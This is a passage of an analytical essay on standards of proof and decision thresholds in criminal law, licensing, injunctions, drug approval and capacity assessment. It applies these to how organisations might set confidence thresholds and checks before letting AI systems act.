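According to Ross, a court that convicts someone tells the public that they may blame that person. Ross argues that blame requires an actual belief in guilt, and that a high probability of guilt isn't always enough for that belief. If 75% of the people at a concert got in without paying, each person there is 75% likely to be a gate-crasher, but it would be unfair to pick one and blame them. Similarly, parents who know only that one of their two children drew on the wall don't half-blame each child.

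A verdict should also settle whether the defendant is guilty, because it would be strange for a community to punish someone while still regarding their guilt as open. Ross therefore requires the evidence for any conviction to be at least strong enough for a reasonable observer to believe that the defendant is guilty, however useful the conviction might be.

Ross thinks that, above the floor, the evidence needed depends on the harm of being wrong. You should be surer that a meal contains no nuts if the guest has a fatal allergy to them. Similarly, judges in a country that cuts off thieves' hands should require stronger proof than judges in a country that fines them. The result is a *one-way standard*, which the harm of punishing an innocent person can raise but the harm of freeing a guilty person can never lower.

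To explain why only one error should count, Ross imagines that you have looked at an accusation of sexual wrongdoing and found the evidence too weak to justify blame. Someone then reminds you how dangerous it is to overlook a sexual offender. That is a good reason to look at the evidence again, but it doesn't make the same evidence strong enough. It might justify precautions that don't involve blame, such as keeping the person out of certain jobs. Ross adds that a not guilty verdict means only that the prosecution has failed to prove its case, not that the defendant is innocent.

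This is a persuasive defence of the floor, but a weaker justification for a one-way rule above it. Suppose believing someone is guilty requires a 90% probability of guilt, and a life sentence raises the standard to 97%. If a court then tries 100 murder defendants who are each 95% likely to be guilty, it must free all of them, including about 95 murderers. The evidence against each defendant exceeds the 90% floor, so Ross's point about blaming people on weak evidence doesn't explain why the court should ignore the danger from those 95. Precautions short of blame can't replace a conviction either, because they don't usually include locking someone up.

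The examples of the meal and the thief don't settle whether the one-way rule is right. The meal is worth about the same to both guests, and the theft is the same crime in both countries. Only the harm of a mistake has clearly grown, so the ordinary formula H / (B + H) also requires more certainty. To support the one-way rule, Ross would need an example in which what we lose by holding back grows just as fast and we still want stronger proof.

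The one-way rule also puts no natural limit on the standard of proof, since harsher punishments raise it and nothing lowers it. Ross takes this partly as a reason to avoid very harsh punishments. He also mentions, but doesn't develop, the idea that people have a right not to be mistakenly convicted, and that this right is stronger when the punishment is worse. That right might be a better basis for treating the two errors differently, because it doesn't depend on a theory of belief.

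### What juries do

Courts may already apply different standards of proof in practice. Bindler and Hjalmarsson (2018) studied more than 200,000 historical cases from England, which stopped using death or transportation to the colonies as punishment for certain crimes at different times. Ross reports that conviction rates for the same crimes rose markedly after these changes. Mock-jury studies also generally find that people are more reluctant to convict when the punishment is harsher.

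The historical results fit the idea that jurors wanted more proof before sending someone to be hanged. But some jurors may have acquitted defendants they were sure were guilty because they thought death was too severe. Ross considers this less likely because the death penalty had wide public support at the time, although he accepts that the evidence is ambiguous. The study also compares different punishments for the same crime, so it doesn't show what jurors do when the crime itself is worse and a false acquittal would also do more harm.

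A serious charge can also need more evidence even if the standard of proof stays the same. The eighteenth-century jurist Cesare Beccaria thought that worse crimes were rarer, so a court should start out more sceptical. Suppose 10% of the suspects in one kind of case are guilty, but only 1% in another. To be 91% sure of guilt in the first kind, a court needs evidence that is about 90 times as likely if the suspect is guilty as if they are innocent. In the second kind, the evidence must be about 1,000 times as likely. This argument depends on how rare a crime is rather than how serious it is, so it wouldn't apply to a serious crime that is common.

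If jurors are supposed to adjust their standard of proof to the punishment, they need to know what the punishment would be. Ross would tell them the usual range of sentences, which judges who try cases alone already know.

### A standard does not fix the number of errors

DeKay (1996), in *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof*, explains that the same standard of proof can produce any ratio of errors, depending on how many defendants are guilty and how well courts can tell them apart from the innocent. Kaplan's 91% standard therefore does not guarantee that courts will free ten guilty people for each innocent person they convict.

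Suppose a court tries 1,000 people, and the evidence makes each 95% likely to be guilty. The court convicts everyone, including about 50 innocent people. If the evidence made each only 90% likely to be guilty, the court would acquit everyone, including about 900 guilty people.

Under Kaplan's weighting of errors, the court is right both times. In the first case, the 50 false convictions did 500 units of harm, but acquitting everyone would have done 950. In the second, the 900 false acquittals did 900 units of harm, but convicting everyone would have done 1,000. A company could likewise draw the wrong conclusion by counting its AI system's mistakes. Even if the system took 50 wrongful actions and missed no benefits, its threshold may be correct.

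Kaplow gives a more extreme example. If the threat of punishment deterred every crime, everyone the courts convicted would be innocent, so the ratio of correct to mistaken convictions would be zero.

Kaplow's model also includes what people do before any trial. A lower standard of proof deters more harmful acts, but it also discourages harmless ones that a court could mistake for them, an effect economists call chilling. For example, doctors who worry about malpractice claims may avoid high-risk patients.

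The best standard depends on the size of both effects. Kaplow would accept fairly weak evidence for a crime that does enormous damage, is easy to deter and resembles little innocent activity. He would require very strong evidence for a crime that does little damage, is hard to deter and resembles a lot of useful activity.

Raising the standard can lead to more false convictions. Suppose a country investigates 1,000 robberies a year and 2% of the investigations end with an innocent person convicted, for a total of 20 false convictions. A stricter standard lowers the rate to 1.5%, but if it also weakens deterrence and robberies rise to 1,600, there will be 24 false convictions. These figures are invented, and Kaplow says only that such a result is plausible. He acknowledges that setting real standards this way would require evidence that is hard to get.

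### Precise or flexible standards

Jellema's article, published in the 2026 volume of the journal *Quaestio Facti* in a group of papers honouring Laudan, is about preventive detention, where a court locks someone up for what they might do. Jellema thinks decision theory suits these cases better than it suits ordinary trials, because preventive detention is meant to prevent harm rather than to give anyone what they deserve.

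Jellema imagines a law that allows courts to send repeat violent offenders to a treatment centre for up to two years. Leaving a dangerous person free is the worst outcome and scores −1. At first, Jellema gives −0.1 to detaining a harmless person, −0.05 to detaining a dangerous one and 0 to leaving a harmless person free. With these values, the four-value formula allows detention when the probability that the person is dangerous is at least about 10%.

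Jellema finds this far too low and reconsiders the values. The tenfold gap between the errors came from comparing three days in hospital with a killing, which doesn't fit two years of detention or a minor assault. Jellema changes the score for detaining a harmless person to −0.7 and for detaining a dangerous one to −0.35, which raises the standard to 52%. A critic might object that Jellema adjusted the values until the answer looked right, but Jellema openly defends moving back and forth between values and results, which philosophers call *reflective equilibrium*, and argues that it at least shows others which assumptions to dispute.

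Surveys are unlikely to produce agreement on how bad each kind of error is. Jellema describes a survey about physical restraints in psychiatric hospitals. The median former patient thought one unnecessary use was as bad as 141 failures to use restraints when they were needed. The median psychiatrist thought one such failure was as bad as seven unnecessary uses. Kaplan's formula turns these answers into standards of proof of 99% and 13%.

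People who agree on the values may still need different standards for different cases. Jellema calculates a standard of 9% for a short detention that might prevent a murder, and 91% for a two-year detention that might prevent a minor assault. Any single number would be badly wrong for at least one of these cases. A vague word such as "likely" lets judges adapt the standard to the case, but they may do so in very different ways. When researchers asked judges how probable violence must be to justify a short stay in a psychiatric hospital, the judges' answers ranged from 1% to 56%. In another study, changing the instruction from "very likely" to "extremely likely" made essentially no difference to the verdicts.

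Jellema favours some flexibility but wants judges to have more guidance than the word "likely" provides. Lawmakers could set several standards for narrower groups of cases, or list what a judge must weigh, such as the seriousness of the threatened harm and the chance of preventing it. Ross suggests that algorithms might one day make it practical to set a separate standard for each case, but he leaves open whether that would be a good idea.

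The probability itself can also hide a judgement about which of the two errors is worse. Jellema mentions the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, whose designers made it lean towards overestimating risk because they considered underestimates more serious. If a court then uses a low standard of proof for the same reason, it counts the seriousness of that error twice. The same could happen if a developer made an AI system report less confidence on dangerous tasks and a customer also raised the confidence threshold for those tasks.

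Courts can also respond to uncertain evidence by imposing a smaller punishment. Teichman argues that criminal law already does this through how it defines offences. Prosecutors who can't prove a completed crime may still be able to prove an attempt or an act of preparation, which usually carry lighter sentences. If an AI system falls short of the threshold for acting alone, an organisation can likewise let it prepare actions for a person to approve.

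### Which arguments depend on blame

Ross's floor depends on the link between conviction and blame. A hospital that lets an AI system give a clot-dissolving drug isn't blaming the patient for anything, so nobody has to believe outright that the patient is having a stroke. In the earlier example, the drug was worth giving at any probability of stroke above 9%, but no court could fairly convict someone on a 9% probability of guilt, whatever the benefits.

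Retribution also has no role in deciding whether to deploy AI. In a trial, part of the value of a true conviction may be that a guilty person gets what they deserve, whereas the value of a correct action by an AI system is the good that it does. Restricting the system isn't a punishment for it either, so neither the presumption of innocence nor the fear of punishing the innocent is a reason for or against letting it act.

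Deterrence and chilling happen when people change their behaviour to avoid a possible penalty. A rule that only determines whether an AI system may act carries no such penalty, although it may affect how much developers spend on the system's reliability. Kaplow treats permission for future conduct, such as drug approval, as a separate problem.

The one-way standard is also harder to defend when both kinds of error harm the same person. In a trial, a false conviction harms the accused, while the public bears most of the risk from a false acquittal. A stroke patient can be harmed by mistaken treatment or by missed treatment, so a rule that ignores missed treatment doesn't protect the patient.

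An argument from rights could still apply when the people put at risk are not the people who benefit. If a self-driving van delivers parcels faster but endangers pedestrians, the pedestrians may have a claim to protection that the customers' convenience can't outweigh, even though nobody is accusing them of anything. Some AI systems are also used to accuse people. If a system stops someone's welfare payments for suspected fraud, that person is in much the same position as a defendant, and Ross's floor applies to the system's decision as much as it would to a clerk's.

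## How do courts and drug regulators decide on permission when both errors are costly?

An organisation that lets an AI system make payments or order drugs is deciding what will happen next, while a criminal court judges something that has already happened. The organisation's decision is closer to issuing a driving licence, freezing a disputed activity until a trial, or approving a medicine. Officials who make those decisions also work from incomplete evidence, and they can do serious harm whether they say yes or no.

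### Licensing

Kaplow treats licensing separately because it controls conduct directly instead of through deterrence. A licence holder can act, with whatever benefits and harms follow, and an unsuccessful applicant cannot. Kaplow's examples include drivers, doctors, restaurants, nuclear power plants and large company mergers. The decision depends on whether the particular applicant would do harm, as it does for an AI system awaiting permission.

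In Kaplow's model, a tribunal must choose how strong the evidence of likely harm from an applicant's activity has to be before it refuses permission. A low evidence threshold therefore makes the rule strict, which is the opposite of what a low confidence threshold does. To find the best level, Kaplow asks what would happen if the tribunal lowered its threshold slightly and so refused a few applicants it would otherwise have accepted. The gain from refusing the harmful ones is the product of three numbers, and the loss from refusing the harmless ones is the product of three others.

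| | Gain from refusing harmful applicants | Loss from refusing harmless applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of applicants | How many would do harm | How many would not |
| Evidence | How often a harmful applicant produces evidence of this strength | How often a harmless applicant produces it |
| Value of each refusal | Harm avoided, minus the applicant's own benefit | The applicant's own benefit |

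If the gain is larger, the tribunal should lower its threshold. If the loss is larger, it should raise it.

Suppose 1,000 people take a driving test and 100 of them would be dangerous on the road. A dangerous driver would do $50,000 of harm and get $10,000 of benefit from driving, so refusing one a license gains $40,000. Refusing a safe driver loses $10,000. Suppose also that 30% of the dangerous drivers and 2% of the safe ones get the same score, or 30 dangerous drivers and 18 safe ones. Failing all 48 gains $1.2 million and loses $180,000, so the examiner should fail them.

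If only 10 of the 1,000 were dangerous, 3 dangerous drivers and about 20 safe ones would get the same score. Failing them would gain $120,000 and lose about $200,000, so the examiner should now pass them. The decision changes only because the *base rate*, the share of applicants who are dangerous, is different. The test and the harm of a crash are the same as before.

The confidence threshold gives the same answers. With H at $40,000 and B at $10,000, the examiner should be at least 80% sure that a driver is safe. A driver with that score is about 38% likely to be safe in the first group of applicants and 87% likely in the second. The top two rows of the table determine this probability, and the bottom row determines the threshold.

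Many people dislike using base rates in court because doing so seems to hold other people's conduct against the defendant. Kaplow's deterrence model doesn't need base rates to find the best threshold. But he argues that in licensing they can raise or lower the threshold substantially, and that ignoring them would be like a doctor interpreting a test result without considering how common the disease is. Likewise, a good score on an AI safety test is less reassuring for a type of system that usually fails in real use than for one that rarely does.

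Kaplow also doubts that licensing should use the usual civil court rule, which requires a claim to be more likely true than not. The rule leaves out the bottom row of the table, so it would give the right threshold only by coincidence. He thinks an examiner should be much surer about a driver who will carry hazardous substances than about an ordinary motorist, which fits the formula provided the damage from a crash grows faster than the value of the journey. He also notes that cheap, nearly harmless treatments, such as some vitamins, can be worth taking even if they will probably do nothing.

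In this model, whether the law starts from permission or prohibition matters only in exact ties, because the tribunal compares the same two outcomes either way. For example, people may not drive until they get a licence, but they may go about their lives unless a court commits them to a hospital. This result assumes that the evidence is free and already available to the tribunal. If applying is expensive, people with little to gain won't apply, even if they would do no harm. If the evidence takes years to arrive, somebody has to decide what happens in the meantime.

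### Stopping someone before the trial

Courts face that problem when one side asks for a *preliminary injunction*, an order that restrains the other side until a trial can settle who is right. Posner (1986), in *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited*, an opinion for a US appeals court, set out the choice as a formula. A judge should grant the injunction only if

P × Hp > (1 − P) × Hd

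P is the probability that the plaintiff, who wants the injunction, will win at trial. Hp is the harm to the plaintiff if the judge wrongly refuses it, and Hd is the harm to the defendant if the judge wrongly grants it. Both include only *irreparable* harm, which the court could not later remedy with money.

Suppose a distributor would lose $9 million it could never recover if its supplier cut it off before the trial, and an injunction would cost the supplier $3 million. The distributor needs only a 25% chance of winning to justify the injunction, because 0.25 × 9 equals 0.75 × 3. If it stood to lose just $1 million, it would need a 75% chance. The required chance falls as the harm an injunction would prevent grows relative to the harm it would cause, but multiplying both losses by ten doesn't change it.

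From the supplier's side, this rule is the same confidence threshold as before. The judge should let the supplier go ahead if the probability that it is in the right is at least Hp / (Hp + Hd). This threshold is 75% when the distributor could lose $9 million and 25% when the distributor could lose $1 million.

The real case was about surgical staplers. Hospital Products, a small manufacturer, had told dealers that American Hospital Supply was no longer its distributor. The distributor had advanced it millions of dollars and held unsold stock estimated at between $10 million and almost $30 million. Posner considered the threatened loss irreparable mainly because Hospital Products was insolvent and probably couldn't pay damages after a trial. If the injunction turned out to be a mistake, Hospital Products could claim against a $5 million bond the distributor had posted. The court upheld the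 injunction.

The bond reduced the cost of one of the two errors, which lowered the probability that the distributor needed. A company could similarly set aside money to compensate anyone its AI agent harms, but this only works for harm that money can repair.

Posner never put numbers into his formula, and he described it as a summary of the factors courts already considered, not a new legal standard. Judge Luther Swygert dissented. He thought a judge's discretion could not be reduced to mathematics, and he expected lawyers to start presenting their arguments as calculations. Although a made-up figure can look more reliable than it is, a judge who avoids numbers still has to compare the two harms, and writing the comparison down makes it harder to forget one of them.

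Lichtman (2007), in *Irreparable Benefits*, objects that the formula itself forgets something. Suppose a court wrongly lets a company continue research that infringes a rival's patent. The patent holder suffers a loss, and the infringer also makes a gain that it had no right to. Lichtman would count both, because undeserved gains encourage companies to infringe patents instead of inventing alternatives. His version of the rule is

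P × (Hp + Bd) > (1 − P) × (Hd + Bp)

Bd is what the defendant wrongly gains if the judge refuses the injunction, and Bp is what the plaintiff wrongly gains if the judge grants it. Both differ from B, the gain from a right action.

The change can reverse a decision. If a patent holder has a 40% chance of winning and could lose $6 million, while the defendant could lose $3 million, a judge using Posner's formula compares $2.4 million with $1.8 million and grants the injunction. If the defendant could also wrongly gain $1 million and the patent holder $5 million, a judge using Lichtman's version compares $2.8 million with $4.8 million and denies it. When each side's wrongful gain equals its own possible loss, the amounts cancel out and the judge should favour whichever side will probably win.

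Lichtman argues that a windfall for one side isn't always a gain for society, even if nobody else loses by it, because patent law sets rewards deliberately and a windfall distorts them. This is convincing for patents but less so for medicine, where nobody would want to undo a patient's recovery because the drug was wrongly approved. AI deployment can resemble either. If a company wins customers by releasing an unsafe system early and keeps them after a regulator bans it, its competitors have a reason to do the same.

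Lichtman also doubts that judges can estimate irreparable harm well, since courts often call a harm irreparable because it is hard to measure. He would keep all the factors but give most weight to which side is likely to win, which judges have practice in assessing. Considering only that factor would minimise the number of mistakes. Considering the harms as well leads to more mistakes, which are meant to be less serious but may not be if the harms are poorly estimated. A company that can only guess at B and H for each of its tasks has the same difficulty. Even so, a rough guess is enough to distinguish a task where the harm from an error is nine times the benefit from one where it is a third of the benefit.

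The US Supreme Court set a stricter test in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008). Environmental groups wanted to limit the navy's use of sonar in training off California because of the danger to whales and other marine mammals. The lower courts had accepted that a plaintiff with a strong case needed to show only a possibility of irreparable harm. The Supreme Court required plaintiffs to show that they are likely to win, that they are likely to suffer irreparable harm, that the balance of hardships favours them, and that an injunction would be in the public interest.

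On the strictest reading, a plaintiff must meet each of these four requirements separately, and a strong showing on one can't make up for a weak showing on another. Suppose a plaintiff has a 30% chance of winning and could lose $100 million without an injunction, while an injunction would cost the defendant $1 million. Posner's formula compares $30 million (30% of $100 million) with $0.7 million (70% of $1 million) and strongly favours the injunction. A court following the strict reading would deny it because the plaintiff will probably lose the case. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, dissenting, did not think the Court had abolished the sliding scale, and appeals courts have since disagreed about how much of it survives.

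Separate hurdles protect defendants from a plaintiff who exaggerates the harm to make up for a weak case, but they also make some very expensive errors unavoidable, as in the $100 million example. In *Winter*, the majority thought the navy's need for realistic training outweighed the possible harm to the animals even if that harm was irreparable, so the outcome didn't depend on which of the two approaches the court used.

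### Approving a drug

Drug regulators can err by approving a drug that doesn't work or by rejecting one that does. They usually limit the *false-positive rate* of a clinical trial, which is the chance that a drug with no effect will pass by luck. The customary limit is 2.5%, whether the drug is for a mild illness or a fatal one. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, point out that medicine took such limits from industries like manufacturing, where wrongly rejecting a good product does much less damage than wrongly rejecting a cancer drug. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has four programmes that speed up work on drugs for serious conditions, but Montazerhodjat and Lo found no sign in the published descriptions that these programmes use a different statistical threshold.

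They calculated what the threshold should be for 25 leading causes of death in the United States. Their method gives each error a cost per patient. Approving a useless drug costs patients its side effects, and rejecting a useful one leaves them with the disease. A national study of disease in 2010 supplied the data for both:

severity = (deaths + years lived with disability) / (deaths + people living with the disease)

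Each year lived with disability has a weight between 0, for full health, and 1, for a loss as bad as death. Mild anaemia has a weight of 0.005, and the terminal phase of cancer without medication has a weight of 0.519. The resulting severity is 0.71 for pancreatic cancer and 0.05 for prostate cancer. The analysis assigns every drug's side effects a severity of 0.07, the figure for medical treatment in general.

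It also assumes that each new drug has an even chance of working. It then finds the trial size and pass mark that minimize total harm, counting harm to people who take a useless drug during the trial and to everyone who has to wait for a useful one.

These costs are the H and B in the confidence threshold, H / (B + H). For pancreatic cancer, the threshold is 0.07 / 0.78, so a regulator should approve a drug that is more than 9% likely to work. The table gives the same calculation for other diseases, with the false-positive rates from the 2015 analysis.

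| Disease | Severity (B) | Confidence threshold | Best false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 9% | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 13% | 16.6% |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 21% | 8.1% |
| Ischaemic stroke | 0.15 | 32% | 4.1% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 58% | 1.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 58% | 1.2% |

The customary 2.5% significance level is much too strict for pancreatic cancer and too lenient for prostate cancer. Montazerhodjat and Lo found that a conventional trial with a 90% chance of detecting a useful drug would be the best design only for a disease with a severity of about 0.02 and roughly 17,500 patients. The final journal version, *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019), reaches the same conclusion, with optimal significance levels of 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5%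 for prostate cancer.

The threshold falls as the disease gets worse because the benefit grows while the harm stays at 0.07. Wang and colleagues assumed a fixed benefit and a growing harm in their model of AI agents with stored memories, and reached the opposite conclusion.

### Are the looser thresholds too loose?

The analysis probably overstates the benefit because it counts the whole severity of the disease as the loss from rejecting a useful drug, as if the drug would have cured everyone. Few new cancer drugs come close to that. If a drug removed only a tenth of the burden of pancreatic cancer, B would fall to 0.07 and the confidence threshold would rise from 9% to 50%. The best false-positive rate would then be closer to the 4.5% that the 2015 analysis gives for a viral pneumonia with a severity of 0.07 and a similarly small number of patients. That is still above 2.5% but far below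 27.9%.

Some new drugs are also far more toxic than the average treatment, and a toxic drug could take away a dying patient's last good months. Montazerhodjat and Lo suggest that the regulator account for this by replacing 0.07 with a figure from the drug's earlier trials. If the side effects were five times as bad, the confidence threshold for pancreatic cancer would rise to 33%.

Patients can also say how they would weigh the two errors. *Patient-Centered Clinical Trial Design for Heart Failure Devices via Bayesian Decision Analysis* (Chaudhuri, Adamson and colleagues, 2023) used a survey in which people with heart failure compared imaginary devices that differed in the risk of death or complications and in how many extra years they offered at different levels of physical ability. The best false-positive rate for a trial with 600 patients in each group was 3.2%, slightly above the customary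 2.5%. For riskier devices or more cautious patients, it could be lower than 2.5%. Device manufacturers and the FDA helped fund the study, and employees of both co-wrote it.

A looser threshold could also give companies less reason to develop good drugs and test them properly. If 28% of useless drugs could pass a trial, companies might bring forward candidates they would otherwise have abandoned. If half of all candidates worked, about 22% of the pancreatic cancer drugs approved under the looser rule would be useless. If companies brought forward so many weak candidates that only one in ten worked, that share would rise to about 72%. Kaplow's point about base rates applies here, but the rule itself also changes the base rate.

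The regulator could respond by tightening the rule. If one drug in ten is useful and the trial stays the same size, the best false-positive rate for pancreatic cancer falls from 27.9% to about 8.5%. The regulator could also make approval temporary, so that a drug loses its licence unless further evidence confirms it works. That would keep some pressure on companies, although patients who can already get a drug may not want to join a trial in which they might receive a placebo. Easier approval could also attract research into diseases that companies now neglect. Kaplow calls such situations mixed cases, because refusing permission affects both what people may do and what they invest in, and he would weigh both effects when setting the threshold.

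The FDA has proposed some flexibility in how companies set the threshold for a successful trial. In January 2026 it published a draft of *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products*, which gives non-binding recommendations on methods that combine new trial data with earlier evidence. Ji (2026), in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, explains that a company could define success as a high enough probability that the drug has a worthwhile effect. The company could choose that probability to limit false positives in the usual way or, if the FDA agrees, base it on other measures, such as the chance of reaching a correct decision. According to Hogan Lovells' *FDA signals long-awaited embrace of Bayesian methods in drug and biologic trials*, the draft is the agency's clearest endorsement so far of using such methods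 for the main analysis of a drug trial. Companies would still have to justify how they use earlier data and show that it doesn't bias the results.

### When refusal leaves someone badly off

Acting on weaker evidence is justified for the patient with pancreatic cancer and the distributor with an insolvent supplier because both stand to lose a great deal if refused, and nobody can compensate them later. A serious disease is not enough by itself. Prostate cancer kills many people, but Montazerhodjat and Lo attribute its low severity score to existing treatments, which leave less for a new drug to add.

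The same AI system can therefore warrant more freedom in one place than in another. Suppose a system can order the clot-dissolving drug for a stroke, and a wrong order does 10 units of harm. In a remote clinic with no specialist available for hours, a right order might do 40 units of good compared with waiting, so the system should act if it is more than 20% likely to be right. In a city hospital where a specialist will decide within minutes, a right order might do only 2 units of good, so the system should act only if it is more than 83% likely to be right. A rule that tiers permission by how much harm a wrong injection could do would give the system the same permission in both places.

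Having little to lose gives people a reason to accept risks to themselves, but not to impose risks on others. Posner's formula counts the harm to the defendant in full, however desperate the plaintiff is.

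## Do higher stakes call for more ability, more evidence or more checking?

Patients can accept a risk to themselves only if they are able to make the decision, an ability that doctors and lawyers call *decision-making capacity*. A patient who has it may refuse even life-saving treatment, but if a patient lacks it, someone else decides. An assessor can err by leaving a confused patient to come to harm or by overruling a patient who understood the choice. Ethicists and judges have argued since the 1980s about whether riskier choices require more capacity. An organisation faces a similar question when it judges whether an AI system is good enough for a higher-stakes task.

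### The sliding scale

Berens and Kim (2022), in *Should Assessments of Decision-Making Capacity Be Risk-Sensitive?*, trace the debate to a 1984 article by the bioethicist James Drane, who summed up his view as "The greater the risk, the stricter the standard". Buchanan and Brock (1986), in *Deciding for Others*, argued that the standard should depend partly on the likely harm or benefit of the patient's choice. On this *sliding scale*, a patient needs little ability to choose between two similar antibiotics and a great deal to have life support withdrawn. The English judge Lord Donaldson took the same view in 1992.

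The idea is intuitively appealing. Pugh (2024), in *Capacity, Autonomy, and Risk*, discusses an example from the philosopher Ian Wilks, in which an acrobat of middling ability seems competent to walk a tightrope with a safety net but not without one. The confidence threshold explains this. Removing the net makes a fall much worse but leaves the value of a successful walk about the same, so H grows and B does not. Pugh objects that the comparison doesn't apply to patients, because being good at tightrope walking includes not getting hurt, while people can be perfectly able to decide and still choose something bad for them.

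Berens and Kim found seven publications that defend the sliding scale on the grounds that, as the risk rises, letting an incapable patient decide becomes more damaging than overruling a capable one. That holds only if the harm of overruling a capable patient doesn't grow just as fast. Pugh points out that it may, because risky decisions can also have the greatest effect on whether people live by their own values. For example, forcing an amputation on a capable patient is a much worse wrong than overruling them about an antibiotic.

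The philosopher Mark Wicclair raised a different problem in 1991. If a patient needs a safe operation to remove an early cancer, agreeing carries little risk and refusing could be fatal. On a sliding scale, the same patient might therefore be competent to accept the operation but not to refuse it. Wicclair found this odd, because either answer requires the patient to understand what will happen with and without the operation.

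Wilks (1997), in *The Debate over Risk-related Standards of Competence*, denies that this is a genuine problem. Den Hartogh (2015), in *Do we need a threshold conception of competence?*, agrees with Wicclair but thinks the objection defeats only some versions of the scale. A doctor can still require more ability for the whole choice when one option is dangerous, and a patient who falls short then can't validly consent or refuse. This rarely comes up in practice because doctors seldom assess the competence of a patient who agrees with them.

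The lopsided result isn't strange for an AI system. Capacity gives a patient the authority to decide either way, even wrongly, whereas an organisation grants permission because it expects the system's actions to do more good than harm. A bank can sensibly let a system stop a suspicious payment but not release one, if wrongly stopping a payment delays it by an hour and wrongly releasing one loses the whole sum.

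The legal scholar Elyn Saks asked "who is to define harm?" If the assessor defines it, patients must meet a higher standard because they disagree with their doctor about what matters in life. An organisation that estimates B and H for a medical AI system faces the same problem. Two stroke patients may differ about whether survival with severe disability is better than death, and a system that uses one figure for both will be wrong about at least one of them.

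Psychiatrists use the sliding scale. *Difficult Capacity Cases*, an interview study of psychiatrists in general hospitals, describes a woman with anorexia and trouble swallowing whom one assessor judged unable to decide what to eat. A speech and language therapist then explained that certain foods were less likely to choke her than people had thought, and a psychiatrist judged that she had capacity. The two judgements came from different assessors, so the lower risk may not fully explain the difference.

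### Three things that can rise with risk

*Risk and Capacity* (Shipsides, Ruck Keene and Martin, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of sliding scale that doctors and judges often treat as one. Each has a counterpart for AI systems.

| What rises with the risk | For a patient | For an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Ability required | The patient must understand and weigh the facts better | The system must be right more often |
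| Evidence required | The same ability is enough, but the assessor must be surer that the patient has it | The same reliability is enough, but the organisation must be surer that the system has it |
| Effort put into the assessment | The assessor spends more time or calls in a specialist | The organisation runs more tests or checks more actions |

Ability, evidence and checking are easy to confuse. *Assisted death in eating disorders*, a review of cases, includes a table in which riskier decisions need "more evidence (and/or degree) of capacity". A doctor can't tell from this wording whether the patient must be more able or the doctor must be more certain.

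Berens and Kim reviewed 41 publications that argued for or against the sliding scale. Of these, 22 wanted the required ability to rise with risk, 12 wanted only the required evidence to rise, and 7 wanted neither. DeMarco (2002), one of the 12, would hold every patient to the same level of ability but ask for clearer proof of it when the risk is high. None of the critics in the review attacked this evidence-based version. That may be only weak evidence that the proposal is sound, because many critics adopted it to keep the intuition that risk matters while avoiding the charge of paternalism.

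As in a criminal court, demanding more proof reduces one kind of error but increases another. Fewer incapable patients make their own decisions, but more capable patients lose control of their treatment. Pugh raises the same objection to requiring patients to demonstrate a higher level of ability.

Pugh would instead have assessors gather better evidence when more is at stake, which can reduce both errors, so nobody has to decide beforehand which one to guard against. He calls this a "quality of evidence" view, although it belongs mostly in the bottom row of the table above. His example is Elliot, who agreed to move into a care home, later broke his leg, and now tells hospital staff that he doesn't want to go back. The nurses worry that he is depressed and confused. An old-age psychiatrist might find that he isn't depressed, which would save him from being wrongly overruled. His daughter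 might report that his new wish contradicts everything he has said before, which would be a reason to talk to him more.

Thorough assessment takes staff time, can distress patients, and may make them doubt their own judgement. Pugh would therefore keep it for the decisions where a mistake matters most.

Wilks doubted that one can separate careful checking from a high standard. He wrote that a teacher who sets an easy exam has lowered the standard for passing. Pugh answers that the easy exam lets more weak students through but doesn't teach them the material. Similarly, a company that cuts an AI safety test from 1,000 cases to 10 knows less about how often its system fails, but the failure rate stays the same.

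English law is now closest to the bottom row. The House of Lords ruled in 2008, in a case about taking a child into care, that serious consequences don't change the ordinary civil standard of proof, which is "more likely than not". Shipsides and colleagues conclude that courts can't demand stronger evidence of incapacity, or accept weaker evidence, because a decision is risky. Risk still has an indirect effect, because a risky decision often involves more to understand. Someone who wants to invest nearly all their savings has to grasp how a loss would affect their ability to pay for care, while someone investing a small fraction doesn't. But risk has this effect only when the riskier decision is also more complex, and a deadly choice can be very simple.

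The duty to investigate rises with risk. In *Arskaya v Ukraine* (2013), a patient who showed symptoms of a mental disorder kept refusing life-saving treatment, and his doctors took the refusals at face value. The European Court of Human Rights found a breach of the right to life because the doctors should have established whether he had the mental capacity to refuse before withholding treatment. When there is no time to assess capacity, Shipsides and colleagues argue, carers need fairly little evidence that a patient lacks it to justify treatment that would protect the patient's vital interests.

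### What a check is worth

How much effort a check justifies depends on its *value of information*, which is how much better the decision will be on average with the answer than without it. Suppose an AI system is 80% likely to be right about an action, and that a right action gains as much as a wrong one loses, so B and H both equal S. The confidence threshold is then 50% at any stakes, so the system clears it, and acting without a check is worth 0.8S − 0.2S, or 0.6S, on average.

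Now suppose a perfect test of whether the action is right costs k. With the test, the organisation would act only in the 80% of cases where the action is right, for an average gain of 0.8S − k. The test is worth buying if this is more than the 0.6S average without it, so 0.2S must exceed k. If the test costs $20, it is worth buying when S is above $100.

Higher stakes have therefore changed what the organisation should do without changing the threshold. With $10,000 at stake, acting at once is worth $6,000 on average and testing first is worth $7,980. A manager who instead responded by raising the required confidence to 90% would stop the system altogether and get nothing.

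But testing takes time, and the delay can reduce the benefit. If it reduces the benefit by a fraction d, testing first is worth 0.8 × (1 − d) × S − k, which is (0.2 − 0.8d) × S − k more than acting at once.

| Benefit lost to delay (d) | Gain from a $20 test | Test pays when S is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.20S − $20 | $100 |
| 10% | 0.12S − $20 | $167 |
| 20% | 0.04S − $20 | $500 |
| 25% | −$20 | Never |
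| 30% | −0.04S − $20 | Never |

If delay wastes more than a quarter of the benefit, testing is a mistake at any stakes, and the net loss grows with the stakes. This is true even though the test is perfect, because it prevents a loss of S in only 20% of cases, while in the other 80% the delay wastes more than a quarter of S.

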